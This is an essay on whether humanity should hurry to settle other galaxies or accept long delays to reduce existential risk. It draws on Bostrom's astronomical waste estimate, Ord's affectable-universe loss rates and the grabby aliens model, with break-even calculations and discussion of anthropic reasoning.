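# Grabby aliens and the cost of delay: expanding sooner versus reducing existential risk

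## Why a small cut in existential risk can outweigh a long delay

If humanity's descendants ever settle other galaxies, each year they delay starting will put a few more galaxies permanently out of reach. But hurrying is also risky, because the technologies that make settlement possible might cause human extinction before anyone leaves. The choice of when to expand therefore depends on how many years of delay a given reduction in that risk is worth.

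Existential risk is the risk of destroying Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtailing its potential. Extinction is the obvious case. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay that criticizes making the reduction of this risk the sole priority, gives another example: a stable global totalitarian regime that nobody ever escapes, where people survive but lose most of what they could have become.

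### What a late start loses

For two physical reasons, delay reduces the resources we can use. Stars burn out, and their energy escapes into empty space until someone arrives to use it. The expansion of space is also accelerating, so light leaving Earth today will eventually reach some receding galaxies but never others.

Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) proposed the name "affectable universe" for the region that something leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances, and it contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those observable from Earth. The radius shrinks by about one light year each year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach. In about 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with our own, will remain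 within reach.

### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated the size of the loss. It addresses total utilitarians, who hold that an outcome is better the more total happiness it contains, no matter whose it is or when it occurs.

Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the concentration of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has about 10^13 stars. A very advanced civilization could use the power of one star to run about 10^42 computations a second, and a human brain performs about 10^17. If a computer running the same processes as a brain would have the same experiences, the supercluster could support 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. A century-long life lasts about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10^28 potential lives, or 10^29 rounded up to a power of ten. If simulated people don't count, the loss is still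 more than 10^13 lives a second, assuming 10^10 biological people around an average star.

A loss of ten trillion lives for every second of delay is far larger than the toll of any famine or war. It seems to imply that a total utilitarian should drop everything else and push technology forward as fast as possible.

Although each second of delay loses so much, Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should care about the probability that settlement happens at all, and hardly about its date. The loss per second is so large only because the whole future is so large, and an existential catastrophe would lose all of that future, while a delay loses a small fraction. Galaxies last for billions of years, but the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10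 million years.

The 10-million-year figure depends on an assumed yearly loss rate, λ, which is the fraction of humanity's eventual territory, or of the value of its future, lost for each year that expansion starts later. If a 10-million-year delay loses 1% of that value, then λ is 0.01 ÷ 10^7, or one part in a billion per year.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that humanity survives to expand if it does not wait, and suppose that waiting T years raises that probability by Δp. Take the value of the future after a catastrophe as zero, and its value after a prompt start as 1. Without the delay, the expected value is p. With it, the expected value is (p + Δp)(1 − λT). Delay pays if

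(p + Δp)(1 − λT) > p,

which rearranges to

λT < Δp/(p + Δp).

The longest T that satisfies this is the break-even delay. With p = 0.9, Δp = 0.01 and λ = 10^-9, the right-hand side is 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011, and the break-even delay is about 11 million years. This is Bostrom's figure with the starting level of risk stated explicitly.

In this rule, Δp has to be the net change in the probability of survival, after subtracting any risk humanity runs while it waits. An extra risk of only one in a million per year of waiting would outweigh the lost territory a thousandfold at λ = 10^-9. The delay that safety can justify is also limited. If p is 0.9, delay can add at most 0.1, so even eliminating the risk entirely would justify giving up no more than a tenth of the future, which is 100 million years of delay at Bostrom's rate.

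### One part in five billion

Ord's estimate of the loss rate is lower than Bostrom's. The radius of the affectable universe is 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by one light year a year. Because a sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, a small fractional change in the radius produces three times that fractional change in the volume. The volume therefore shrinks each year by a fraction of 3 ÷ (16.5 × 10^9) = 1.8 × 10^-10, or about one part in five billion. With 20 billion galaxies in that volume, about three become unreachable each year.

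The argument also holds at speeds well below that of light. Spacecraft that average a tenth of light speed can reach a tenth of the radius, but that radius also shrinks a tenth as fast, so a given delay loses the same proportion. The reachable territory is a thousand times smaller, so speed still matters a great deal for other purposes. Ord finds that the proportional losses are much the same at any speed from 2% of light speed upwards.

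If λ is one part in five billion, the break-even delay for a one-percentage-point cut in risk rises from 11 million years to about 55 million, again with p = 0.9. The table takes Ord's estimates of the share of the reachable universe lost and adds the gain in survival probability needed to offset each loss.

| Delay | Share of reachable universe lost | Gain in survival needed, if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
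| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | about 2 in 10 billion |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.018 percentage points |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.18 percentage points |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1.8 percentage points |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 22.5 percentage points (only 10 are available) |

Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that the relative loss from delay is what matters, though he grants that losing whole galaxies each year might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste". Three galaxies a year is a huge amount of material, but it is a tiny fraction of the 20 billion that an existential catastrophe would lose.

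Bostrom's and Ord's estimates differ by a factor of five because Ord's covers only lost territory, while Bostrom's is based on how long galaxies last and so includes stars burning down. How much the burning matters depends on what a civilization can use for fuel. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. A civilization that learned to exploit this would lose little from the starlight wasted before it arrived. If starlight is the only usable source, the waste matters more, and Bostrom's estimate of one part in a billion is safer.

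An encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, by Pablo, Leo and others, reports a third estimate, which Paul Christiano reached in 2013 by a very different argument. The universe is something over 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if cosmic processes were now destroying its value much faster than one part in 10 billion a year. This is only a prior guess, but it is within a factor of two of Ord's calculation. I would not expect any physical process in an empty universe to raise the annual loss by the many orders of magnitude needed to justify putting faster expansion ahead of reducing existential risk.

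Both physical estimates assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy has a constant density and makes the universe's expansion accelerate. If the acceleration faded enough, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach, and this source of loss would disappear. If it strengthened enough, it would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving a civilization far less time. When Ord wrote, measurements fitted the standard model to within about 10% but did not exclude the alternatives. The estimates also assume that no other civilizations are taking galaxies. Such rivals would raise λ.

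### When the end date moves too

An earlier start isn't guaranteed to be worth anything, although we have so far treated it as worth at least a little. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws humanity's future as a curve, plotting the value achieved at each moment against time, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An "advancement" shifts the curve to the left by a short time δt, so everything happens slightly sooner. A delay is an advancement with negative δt.

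In the first case, something outside human control, such as an asteroid or the death of the Sun, fixes the end date. Sliding the curve left by δt then removes a strip at the front, where value is at its present level v₀, and adds one at the back, where it is at its final level v_τ. The gain is about (v_τ − v₀)δt, which could be large if life at the end is much better than today, or if there is much more of it.

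Now suppose that the end date depends on progress itself, for example because some invention kills everyone soon after its discovery. Reaching every stage of development a year sooner means reaching that invention a year sooner, so no new strip appears at the back. The strip at the front is still lost, so the advancement loses about v₀δt overall. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. The essay lists supervolcanoes and asteroids as endings with a fixed date, and nuclear war, exhausted resources and creeping bureaucracy as endings that progress could bring forward.

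A blog reply, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, argues that speed is still the better choice under uncertainty, because worlds with a fixed external end probably last longer and hold more value. Ord's formulas partly support this. If q is the probability that the end date is fixed, v₀ is today's level of value and v_τ is the final level, the expected gain per unit of time is q(v_τ − v₀) − (1 − q)v₀, or qv_τ − v₀. At even odds, an advancement has a positive expected gain if the final level of value is more than twice today's.

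Galaxies recede whether or not we act, so starting settlement earlier does help, but it helps much less than improving the chance of survival. This is because the value of surviving grows with the length of the future, while the value of an advancement does not. If the future spends most of its length τ on a high plateau, an advancement of δt beats a cut in risk only when δt/τ exceeds the proportional improvement in the chance of survival. This is the break-even rule again, with 1/τ in place of λ. For a future of a million years, gaining one year is worth as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. Advancing all of civilization by a year might take something like a year's work from everyone alive.

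### The moral premises

The physics leaves a wide margin for a small cut in existential risk to outweigh a long delay. The argument could still fail on its ethical assumptions, and it depends most on the assumption that the future should not be discounted.

Suppose that value counts for 1% less for each year before it arrives, simply because it is later. If nearly all the value comes after the start date, the discount rate is far larger than the physical loss rate, and the break-even delay for one percentage point of risk drops from millions of years to 1.1 years. At a discount rate of 0.1%, it is 11 years. Ord has decent grounds for rejecting this kind of discounting. Economists discount money because it earns interest and because richer people get less from each extra dollar, and neither reason applies to well-being itself. In experiments, people show little preference about when benefits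 to others arrive, even if they are impatient about their own.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) mentions the argument that, without discounting, survival is better because a future in which humans never die out has infinite value, while extinction at any date leaves a finite amount. This argument proves too much, since it would justify any finite delay for any cut in the risk, however tiny. Ord avoids the problem by considering only futures of finite length. The break-even rule needs the same restriction if it is to limit the delay that a given cut in risk can justify.

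The argument also depends on the premise that value adds up across people, including people who don't exist yet. Without that premise, the 10^29 lives a second are not a loss to anyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead considers the interests of existing people and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

The argument also assumes that the future is good on balance. If its expected value were negative, the inequality would reverse, so helping humanity survive to expand would do harm and delay would be beneficial. This assumption matters most for work that only reduces the risk of extinction. Preventing a future full of misery is worth more than the rule implies, because every catastrophe has a value of zero under the rule.

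Surviving futures also differ in value. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make civilization 5% worse for the rest of time. Expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.95, so the safer choice would be worse. Bostrom's advice to put existential risk first can fail in such cases, but that is not a reason to expand sooner. At Ord's loss rate, making the future just 0.1% better would offset a delay of five million years.

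The case for patience is stronger if the ten-billionth galaxy adds less value than the first, which many people suspect and see as a reason to doubt the argument. If value grows with the square root of territory, losing a small fraction of the territory reduces value by only half that fraction, and Bostrom's 11 million years become 22 million. Any curve that starts at zero and flattens as it rises has a similar effect. A small loss of territory reduces value by a smaller proportion than it would if every galaxy counted equally, while extinction still eliminates all the value.

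*Beyond Existential Risk* points out a catch when discussing views that put an upper limit on value. If extra well-being matters less as the universe's total grows, and alien civilizations already supply most of that total, then humanity's entire contribution is small enough that its value is nearly proportional to its size. Losing a hundredth of humanity's territory would then remove about a hundredth of the value humanity could add, and the original figure of 11 million years would still hold.

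## What the grabby aliens model says, and how far to trust it

Ord's loss rate leaves out rival civilizations, which might take some of the galaxies within our range before we arrive. Nobody has observed such a civilization, so estimates of their number and distance rely on indirect evidence. Much later work builds on or disputes the estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021).

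In the model, four conditions define grabby civilizations. They all expand at the same speed, clearly change the look of the space they control, and die out only if another grabby civilization displaces them. They also appear at a rate that rises as a power of time, but never inside one another's territory. Aliens who stay at home, die out early or leave no visible mark are "quiet", and many could exist without our noticing.

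Expansion like this has precedent on Earth, where species and cultures have tended to spread into empty territory whenever it held something they could use. Even if most civilizations chose not to expand, or tried and failed, the few that did spread would end up with nearly all the space.

### Three unknowns

The model has three parameters: a power n, a birth rate and a frontier speed, which is how fast the edge of a civilization's territory moves.

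The power comes from an argument the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Suppose an evolutionary step, such as the origin of life, takes *a* years on average, much longer than the *T* years a planet stays habitable. The chance that the step happens in time is then about *T*/*a*. If *n* of these "hard steps" have to happen in order, the chance of completing them all is proportional to *T*^*n*. With *n* = 6, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely. Cancer researchers use the same model, because a tumour typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell, each unlikely within a lifetime.

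Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n. On the rare planets where every step succeeds, the steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 stretches of equal average length, however much the steps differ in difficulty. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life took roughly 0.4 billion years to appear, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. If 1.1 billion years is a typical stretch, then 5.4/(n + 1) = 1.1 and n is 3.9. If 0.4 billion is typical, n is 12.5. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. Two intervals on one planet are weak evidence, and the estimate also depends on applying a law for single planets to whole galaxies, which it often fits only roughly.

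Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate of grabby civilizations from humanity's own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. They assume that we have some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and time are typical of those where grabby civilizations begin. Our date is then a single sample from their birth dates, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about a factor of two. The estimate doesn't depend on whether our descendants ever expand.

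The estimate of how fast grabby civilizations expand is based on our not seeing any. If a civilization set out from a billion light years away and its frontier moved at half the speed of light, its light would reach us a billion years before its ships, ignoring the expansion of space. Observers here would have a long time to see it coming. At 90% of light speed, they would have only about 110 million years. If grabby civilizations expanded slowly, many observers like us should therefore see them, usually filling a patch of sky much larger than the full Moon. We see no such patches, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

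### Why humans seem early

The Sun will last about 10 billion years, and 95% of stars last longer. The smallest, red dwarfs, can burn for up to 20 trillion years. If their planets can support life, most civilizations should arise around small stars in the distant future, because hard steps favor planets that stay habitable longer. With n = 6, a planet habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce a civilization as one habitable for 5 billion. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

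A deadline would explain why we seem to have arisen so early. If grabby civilizations fill the universe within the next few billion years, no one can arise in empty space after that, so the trillions of years when red dwarfs will still be shining no longer count in the comparison. Our date is then ordinary among the civilizations that do arise, even though the deadline does nothing to speed up evolution.

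Most of the puzzle of why humanity appears so early comes from combining hard steps with long-lived stars. S. Jay Olson had already modelled expanding civilizations without the power law, assuming that they appear at a rate proportional to the formation rate of Earth-like planets several billion years earlier, to allow time for evolution. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), humanity arrives only slightly before the average even if no civilization ever expands, so there is little earliness for a deadline to explain.

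Another response is to suppose that red dwarfs' planets are barren. Many of them probably keep one face permanently towards their star, and flares may strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that these conditions rule out life only if life has to follow a path much like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for instance, would avoid most of these problems.

### When the frontiers would meet

To get numerical estimates, Hanson and colleagues simulated a block of space and time and placed 100 million possible births of grabby civilizations in it at random, with more at later dates. They deleted every birth that fell inside territory another civilization had already taken, then scaled the surviving pattern to fit the date when humanity appeared.

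On their estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is well under 1% of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. If we became a grabby civilization, we would meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The table gives the wait until a first meeting in two scenarios.

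| Scenario | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6, half the speed of light | 0.019 billion years | 0.488 billion years | 2.226 billion years |
| n = 12, three quarters of the speed of light | 0.006 billion years | 0.188 billion years | 0.882 billion years |

The waits are shorter in the second row mainly because a higher power makes civilizations appear closer together in time. Expansion speed hardly matters, because faster civilizations also start further apart. The waits assume that both civilizations expand until they meet. If nobody leaves Earth, the other civilization has to cover the whole distance, which takes at least twice as long.

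*What Is At Stake?*, a post on Hanson's blog, says aliens will control all of the universe within a billion years. This is a stronger claim than the paper supports. In the first scenario, the wait before even one meeting is more than 2.2 billion years in a quarter of cases.

The model also implies that searches for quiet aliens are unlikely to succeed unless quiet civilizations vastly outnumber grabby ones. With n = 6, more than 10,000 quiet civilizations would have to arise for each grabby one for us to expect that even one other has ever existed in our galaxy. If each lasts a million years, the ratio has to exceed ten million for us to expect one to be active here now. Someone who thinks humanity has a decent chance of spreading to the stars should therefore expect no other civilization to be active in our galaxy today.

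### Does our early date show that rivals exist?

All of these figures depend on the assumption that grabby civilizations exist. The main evidence for it is how early we appeared in the universe's history, and the strength of that evidence depends on how one should reason from one's own existence.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were a random member of some class of observers, which favours hypotheses that make one typical. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain one civilization or a thousand, SIA would make the universe with a thousand civilizations a thousand times as likely as the universe with one. Under SSA, our existence would favour neither, because both universes contain someone. But if only one of the thousand civilizations would appear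 as early as we did, while a lone civilization was certain to appear that early, SSA would make the universe with one civilization a thousand times as likely as the other.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which extends the work of Olson and of Hanson and colleagues, finds that SIA and SSA give opposite answers about whether we are alone. Its starting assumptions resemble an earlier estimate by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, and give about even odds that fewer than one civilization would arise in a volume the size of the observable universe. After accounting for when we appeared, our planet's history and the lack of visible aliens, the chance that we are alone is less than 0.1% under SIA. It is 85% under SSA, with civilizations at roughly our stage as the class of observers. The SSA figure falls to 64% under more optimistic assumptions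 about how easily life evolves and rises to 92% under more pessimistic ones.

SSA weighs against Hanson and colleagues' conclusion because there is a simpler explanation of our date. If long-lived stars have no habitable planets, we were never early, and no deadline is needed to explain when we appeared. The result is therefore sensitive to prior beliefs about red dwarfs. If we assume that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, and keep broad, flat assumptions about everything else, the chance that we are alone falls to 59%. It falls to 40% if we also set aside our failure to see any alien territory and use only the fact that we aren't inside it.

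The Center on Long-Term Risk also found what looks like an inconsistency in the original argument. Hanson and colleagues estimate n by treating Earth as typical of planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years. They then measure how early we are against civilizations on all planets, including those that stay habitable for trillions of years. If both steps use only the shorter-lived planets, a high n is reasonable, but we aren't especially early. If both steps use all planets, our early date is evidence against combining a high n with very long-lived habitable planets, and the puzzle depends on that combination.

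Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find that our living near a Sun-like star is evidence against red dwarfs hosting the great majority of life, though they could still host about as much as stars like ours. A commenter on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* pointed out that a longer habitable period might come with less biological activity. If evolution on a red dwarf's planet ran at a tenth of the pace for ten times as long, the million-fold advantage would disappear.

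SIA also faces objections. Brewer and colleagues describe the standard one, the "presumptuous philosopher", who becomes almost certain that the universe is crowded without making any astronomical observations. Under their preferred method, which adds a sampling step like SSA's, we can infer from our existence only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer somewhere. There is no agreement on which method is right. Someone who split their confidence evenly between SIA and the 85% version of SSA would put the chance of rivals at a little under 58%.

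### What SIA would imply

SIA favours a universe with many civilizations, but not so many that they would already have overrun the places where people like us could arise. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, shows the trade-off with a simple formula. If expanding civilizations appear at a rate r, the fraction of the universe they have filled by now is 1 − e^(−kr), where k depends on their speed and on when they could first have started. If observers like us arise in proportion to r, but only in the unfilled part, their number is proportional to

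r × e^(−kr).

This is largest when kr = 1, at which point the universe is about 63% full. Kipping offers this result as a rough guide because the calculation leaves out how observers are spread over time.

One simulation takes the density of civilizations from SIA and assumes they travel at 80% of light speed. In it, other civilizations colonize an average of 95% of the reachable universe before anyone from Earth arrives, and they would eventually reach about 70% of the rest. Under different assumptions about speed and planet formation, the 70% figure ranges from roughly half to four fifths, but other civilizations still get most of the territory.

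Anyone who accepts SIA's near-certainty about rivals also has to accept that SIA makes our own expansion less likely. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), by Olson and Ord, treats the rate at which expanding civilizations appear as the rate for civilizations at our stage, multiplied by q, the fraction that go on to expand. We see no expanding civilizations, which limits the product. Within that limit, SIA favours as many civilizations at our stage as possible, so q has to be small. In effect, SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, so the probability that 1% of civilizations expand rises a hundredfold relative to the probability that all of them do.

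### Is the inference a fallacy?

The argument from earliness has the same form as the Doomsday argument, which many people reject. About 100 billion humans have lived so far. If trillions more were to come, we would be surprisingly early, so proponents of the Doomsday argument conclude that humanity will probably end soon.

One diagnosis of what goes wrong, which also applies to aliens, is that the comparison makes sense only for someone who knows physics and the history of the stars but hasn't yet learned their own date. Nobody has ever been in that position, so it is hard to say how probable grabby aliens should have seemed beforehand. If the odds were a million to one against, evidence favouring grabby aliens by a thousand to one would still leave the odds at a thousand to one against. The starting odds may well be low, because the hypothesis needs several things to be true together: civilizations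 must be able to expand fast, last indefinitely, change what they occupy and keep newcomers from arising there.

The same reasoning can also be used to argue against grabby civilizations. If they fill the universe, most observers who ever live will belong to one. We don't, which would be evidence that such civilizations don't fill the universe.

The reversed argument works only if the class of observers includes the inhabitants of grabby civilizations, and Hanson and colleagues compare us only with civilizations at their origin. This choice matters little in the Center on Long-Term Risk's calculation, where including everyone raises the chance that we are alone from 85% to 89%. The objection from low starting odds is harder to answer. Hanson and colleagues can reply that a difficult obstacle only makes grabby civilizations rarer, and that a few exceptions would still take most of the space.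 But the model would fail if nobody could overcome the obstacle, for example if travel between galaxies were impossible in practice.

Aliens who expand without leaving a visible trace don't meet the full definition of grabby, but they still matter to the cost of delay because they can reach galaxies before we do. Humanity's early appearance in the history of the universe is a reason to take such rivals more seriously, but it is too weak to establish that they exist.

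### If there were no hard steps

Biologists and earth scientists have challenged the model on other grounds. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that evolution may have involved no hard steps. On their account, complex cells, animals and humans each became possible only when Earth's surface environment changed to suit them, and humans arose fairly quickly once conditions allowed, which makes us "on time" rather than early or late.

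In the grabby aliens model, time spent waiting for the environment counts as a fixed delay, and fixed delays don't add to n. If all the waiting was for the environment, long-lived planets lose their million-fold advantage, and we don't need a deadline to explain why we appeared when we did. Mills and colleagues present their account as a potential alternative, so n = 6 remains possible, but it is much less secure than the term "middle estimate" suggests.

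Dropping the hard steps would not make rivals less likely, however. If no step is improbable, civilizations at our stage should be common, and the empty sky must mean that very few of them expand. Kipping, who thinks the criticism weakens the grabby aliens model, leaves out hard steps and considers only how often a galaxy launches something that spreads by itself, how fast it travels and when the first could have started. If the earliest began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and moved at a tenth of light speed, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. A launch rate that leaves the universe nearly empty is not far below one that leaves it nearly full, so a modest error in estimating the rate could completely change the answer.

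### If expansion is hard to see

The speed estimate assumes we could recognize alien territory. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges that assumption, arguing that machines might spread between the stars without altering them much. A search of infrared data from the WISE space telescope found no obvious cases of galaxies where someone had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. This is evidence against civilizations that harvest whole galaxies, but not against ones that use only a little of what they reach.

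Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility. If the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed, the empty sky is no longer evidence that frontiers move fast. The date at which we appeared still constrains the birth rate of grabby civilizations, as long as we would know if we were inside one's territory. Astronomers could then look for faint circular borders across the sky. Slower frontiers would barely change when civilizations meet, because the civilizations would also start closer together. But at half the speed, each would end up with about an eighth as many galaxies.

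## What a year of delay costs if rivals are expanding

If grabby civilizations exist, humanity's territory will end where it meets theirs, and every year we wait lets them take a little of what we would have held. This is a reason to hurry only if whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it, other civilizations are on course to reach the galaxies we would miss, and a galaxy is worth less in their hands than in ours.

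Naudé (2023) suggests in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that such a race may be under way. He recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution and keeping the economy growing until we can expand into the galaxy. That advice makes sense only if we would lose a lot by delaying a year.

### Keeping what you reach

Hanson and colleagues assume that civilizations stop where they meet and keep what they hold, but only to make their examples concrete. They leave open whether neighbours would fight or live in peace, and their estimates of when civilizations meet don't depend on the assumption.

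Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that a civilization able to turn matter into energy could burn its resources rather than surrender them. An invader would then lose whatever it had spent on the attack, so invasion makes sense only for someone who wants something other than resources.

Rob Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reaches a similar conclusion from an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Suppose a civilization in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, attacks one in ours. Its lasers would arrive without warning, but the attacker's targeting information would be 5 million years old by the time the beam landed, so anything that moves unpredictably would be safe. Projectiles at 90% of light speed could steer towards their targets, but the defender might have up to 250,000 years' notice and would only need to nudge them off course. An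 invasion fleet would have to brake, which would make it visible for thousands of years. Greater distances help the defender even more. All this applies to a civilization that has already spread out and prepared itself, and ours has not yet done so.

Suppose the argument is wrong, and the stronger of two neighbours takes everything. A year's delay then matters only if it changes who wins. Neighbours' starting dates probably differ by hundreds of millions of years or more, so the chance that a one-year delay decides the contest is perhaps one in a billion. Multiplying that chance by the whole territory gives about the same expected loss as losing a thin strip along a peaceful border.

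Trade would reduce the loss from delay, because galaxies we failed to reach could still produce some of what we wanted. Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts direct conflict at the borders and a wider competition for cultural influence. A slightly larger territory would help only a little in the competition for influence.

### How far a year moves the border

Ord thinks we are probably alone in the affectable universe, but he has roughly estimated how much we would lose by delaying if we aren't. Two civilizations D light years apart that start at the same time and expand at the same fraction f of light speed would meet halfway, so each would control a radius of D/2. If one starts a year late, the other expands f light years before the late one begins. They then split the remaining distance equally, so the border moves f/2 light years toward the late one.

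As a fraction of the radius, the loss is (f/2) ÷ (D/2) = f/D. Volume changes three times as fast as radius, so with neighbours on every side the yearly loss rate is

λ = 3f/D.

For neighbours a billion light years away and a frontier speed close to that of light, this is about one part in 300 million.

The time until the two frontiers meet is t = D/(2f), so the same rate can be written as 3/(2t). This version also works if the rival started long before us, because t is how long our own frontier can expand before it meets theirs. Hanson and colleagues report waits until a first meeting but no loss rates. Putting their waits into the formula gives the third column below. The last column is the break-even delay for a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival, starting from 90%.

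| Scenario and percentile | Wait until first meeting | Loss per year of delay | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6, half light speed, 1st | 0.019 billion years | 8 × 10^-8 | 140,000 years |
| n = 6, half light speed, 25th | 0.488 billion years | 3 × 10^-9 | 3.6 million years |
| n = 6, half light speed, 75th | 2.226 billion years | 7 × 10^-10 | 16 million years |
| n = 12, three quarters light speed, 1st | 0.006 billion years | 2.5 × 10^-7 | 44,000 years |
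| n = 12, three quarters light speed, 25th | 0.188 billion years | 8 × 10^-9 | 1.4 million years |
| n = 12, three quarters light speed, 75th | 0.882 billion years | 1.7 × 10^-9 | 6.5 million years |

Without rivals, the loss is one part in five billion per year of delay. With rivals, the loss in the middle half of cases is roughly 3 to 15 times as large for n = 6 and about 9 to 40 times as large for n = 12.

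These rates are probably too high, because the formula treats every neighbour as being as close as the first one we meet. Accounting for the expansion of space during the journey would raise them, but by less than a tenth over these periods. We can avoid the nearest-neighbour problem by checking the loss against the final size of each territory, which Hanson and colleagues expect to hold 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. At their density of about 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light years), a sphere holding that many has a radius of 0.23 to 1.5 billion light years. If each year of delay moves the border inward by half a light year, the territory loses between one and seven billionths of its volume per year, and less if the frontier moves well below light speed.

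Ord calculates that civilizations would have to be about 3 million light years apart, not much further than Andromeda, for the loss to reach one part in a million a year. The formula becomes unreliable at that range because the positions of individual galaxies matter. Fast rivals more than about 15 billion light years away hardly affect how much we lose by delaying, since the expansion of space already puts territory beyond our reach at that rate. Sandberg notes that if civilizations are rare enough, the accelerating expansion would prevent us from ever meeting another.

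If rivals are expanding, each year of delay loses us a larger share of our territory but fewer galaxies, because our territory is much smaller. Suppose we expand at half the speed of light and meet a neighbour in 488 million years. A sphere with the radius we would reach by then contains about 65,000 of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, and we lose one galaxy for every 5,000 years of delay. If we were alone and expanded at the same speed, we would lose one for about every two years of delay.

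We don't know how close the nearest rivals are, so we have to average the loss rates across the cases in the table. The rates are highest in the cases where we have the least territory to lose. Someone who wants to maximize expected territory should weight each case by the territory at stake, so the cases with distant rivals, or none, count most. The weighted average is therefore closer to one part in five billion than the rate in a typical row is.

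### Ten years against one percentage point

If we first meet rivals in 488 million years, a ten-year delay loses us three parts in 100 million of our territory. By the break-even rule, with p = 0.9, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by slightly less than three in 100 million. Even if the meeting is only 6 million years away, a gain of about two in a million is enough.

A ten-year delay that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point is a mistake only if rivals are already inside our own galaxy. In every row of the table, the break-even delay is about 0.7% of the wait, so the first meeting would have to be less than about 1,400 years away, or 1,500 years if p starts at 0.99 and the extra point makes survival certain. Even at nearly the speed of light, frontiers that meet that soon must already be within 3,000 light years of each other. If the ten years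 added only a hundredth of a percentage point, the threshold would be about 135,000 years, which is still far shorter than any wait in the table.

A nearby rival could threaten our survival as well as our territory. Naudé argues that an advanced civilization that discovered us might destroy us before we could become dangerous. If so, staying weak for longer is a risk. Wiblin puts the chance of an attack in the next thousand years as very low, because nobody has attacked in the past billion years. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because we could only observe a history in which nobody had destroyed Earth.

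In the grabby aliens model with n = 6, there is a 1% chance of a first meeting within 19 million years, or an average of about one in two billion per year. Even if every such meeting would be fatal, ten more years of vulnerability add a risk of only about one in 200 million. If the delay lowers existential risk by one percentage point, that reduction is about two million times as large as the added risk.

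### Starting sooner and moving faster

So far, we have assumed that delay changes only the start date. Frontier speed has a much larger effect. If our frontier moves 1% faster than an equal rival's, we cover 1.01/2.01 of the gap instead of half, which increases our radius by 0.5% and our volume by 1.5%. With 488 million years until the meeting, we would have to start almost five million years earlier to gain as much. In general, a 1% faster frontier gains us as much as a head start of 1% of the time until the meeting.

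Sandberg derives a similar condition for ships. Waiting d years in order to travel a distance L at speed v₂ rather than v₁ gets you there sooner if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

A ship travelling a billion light years at close to light speed can make up for a year's delay in launching if the delay makes it faster by a billionth of the speed of light, or 30 centimetres a second.

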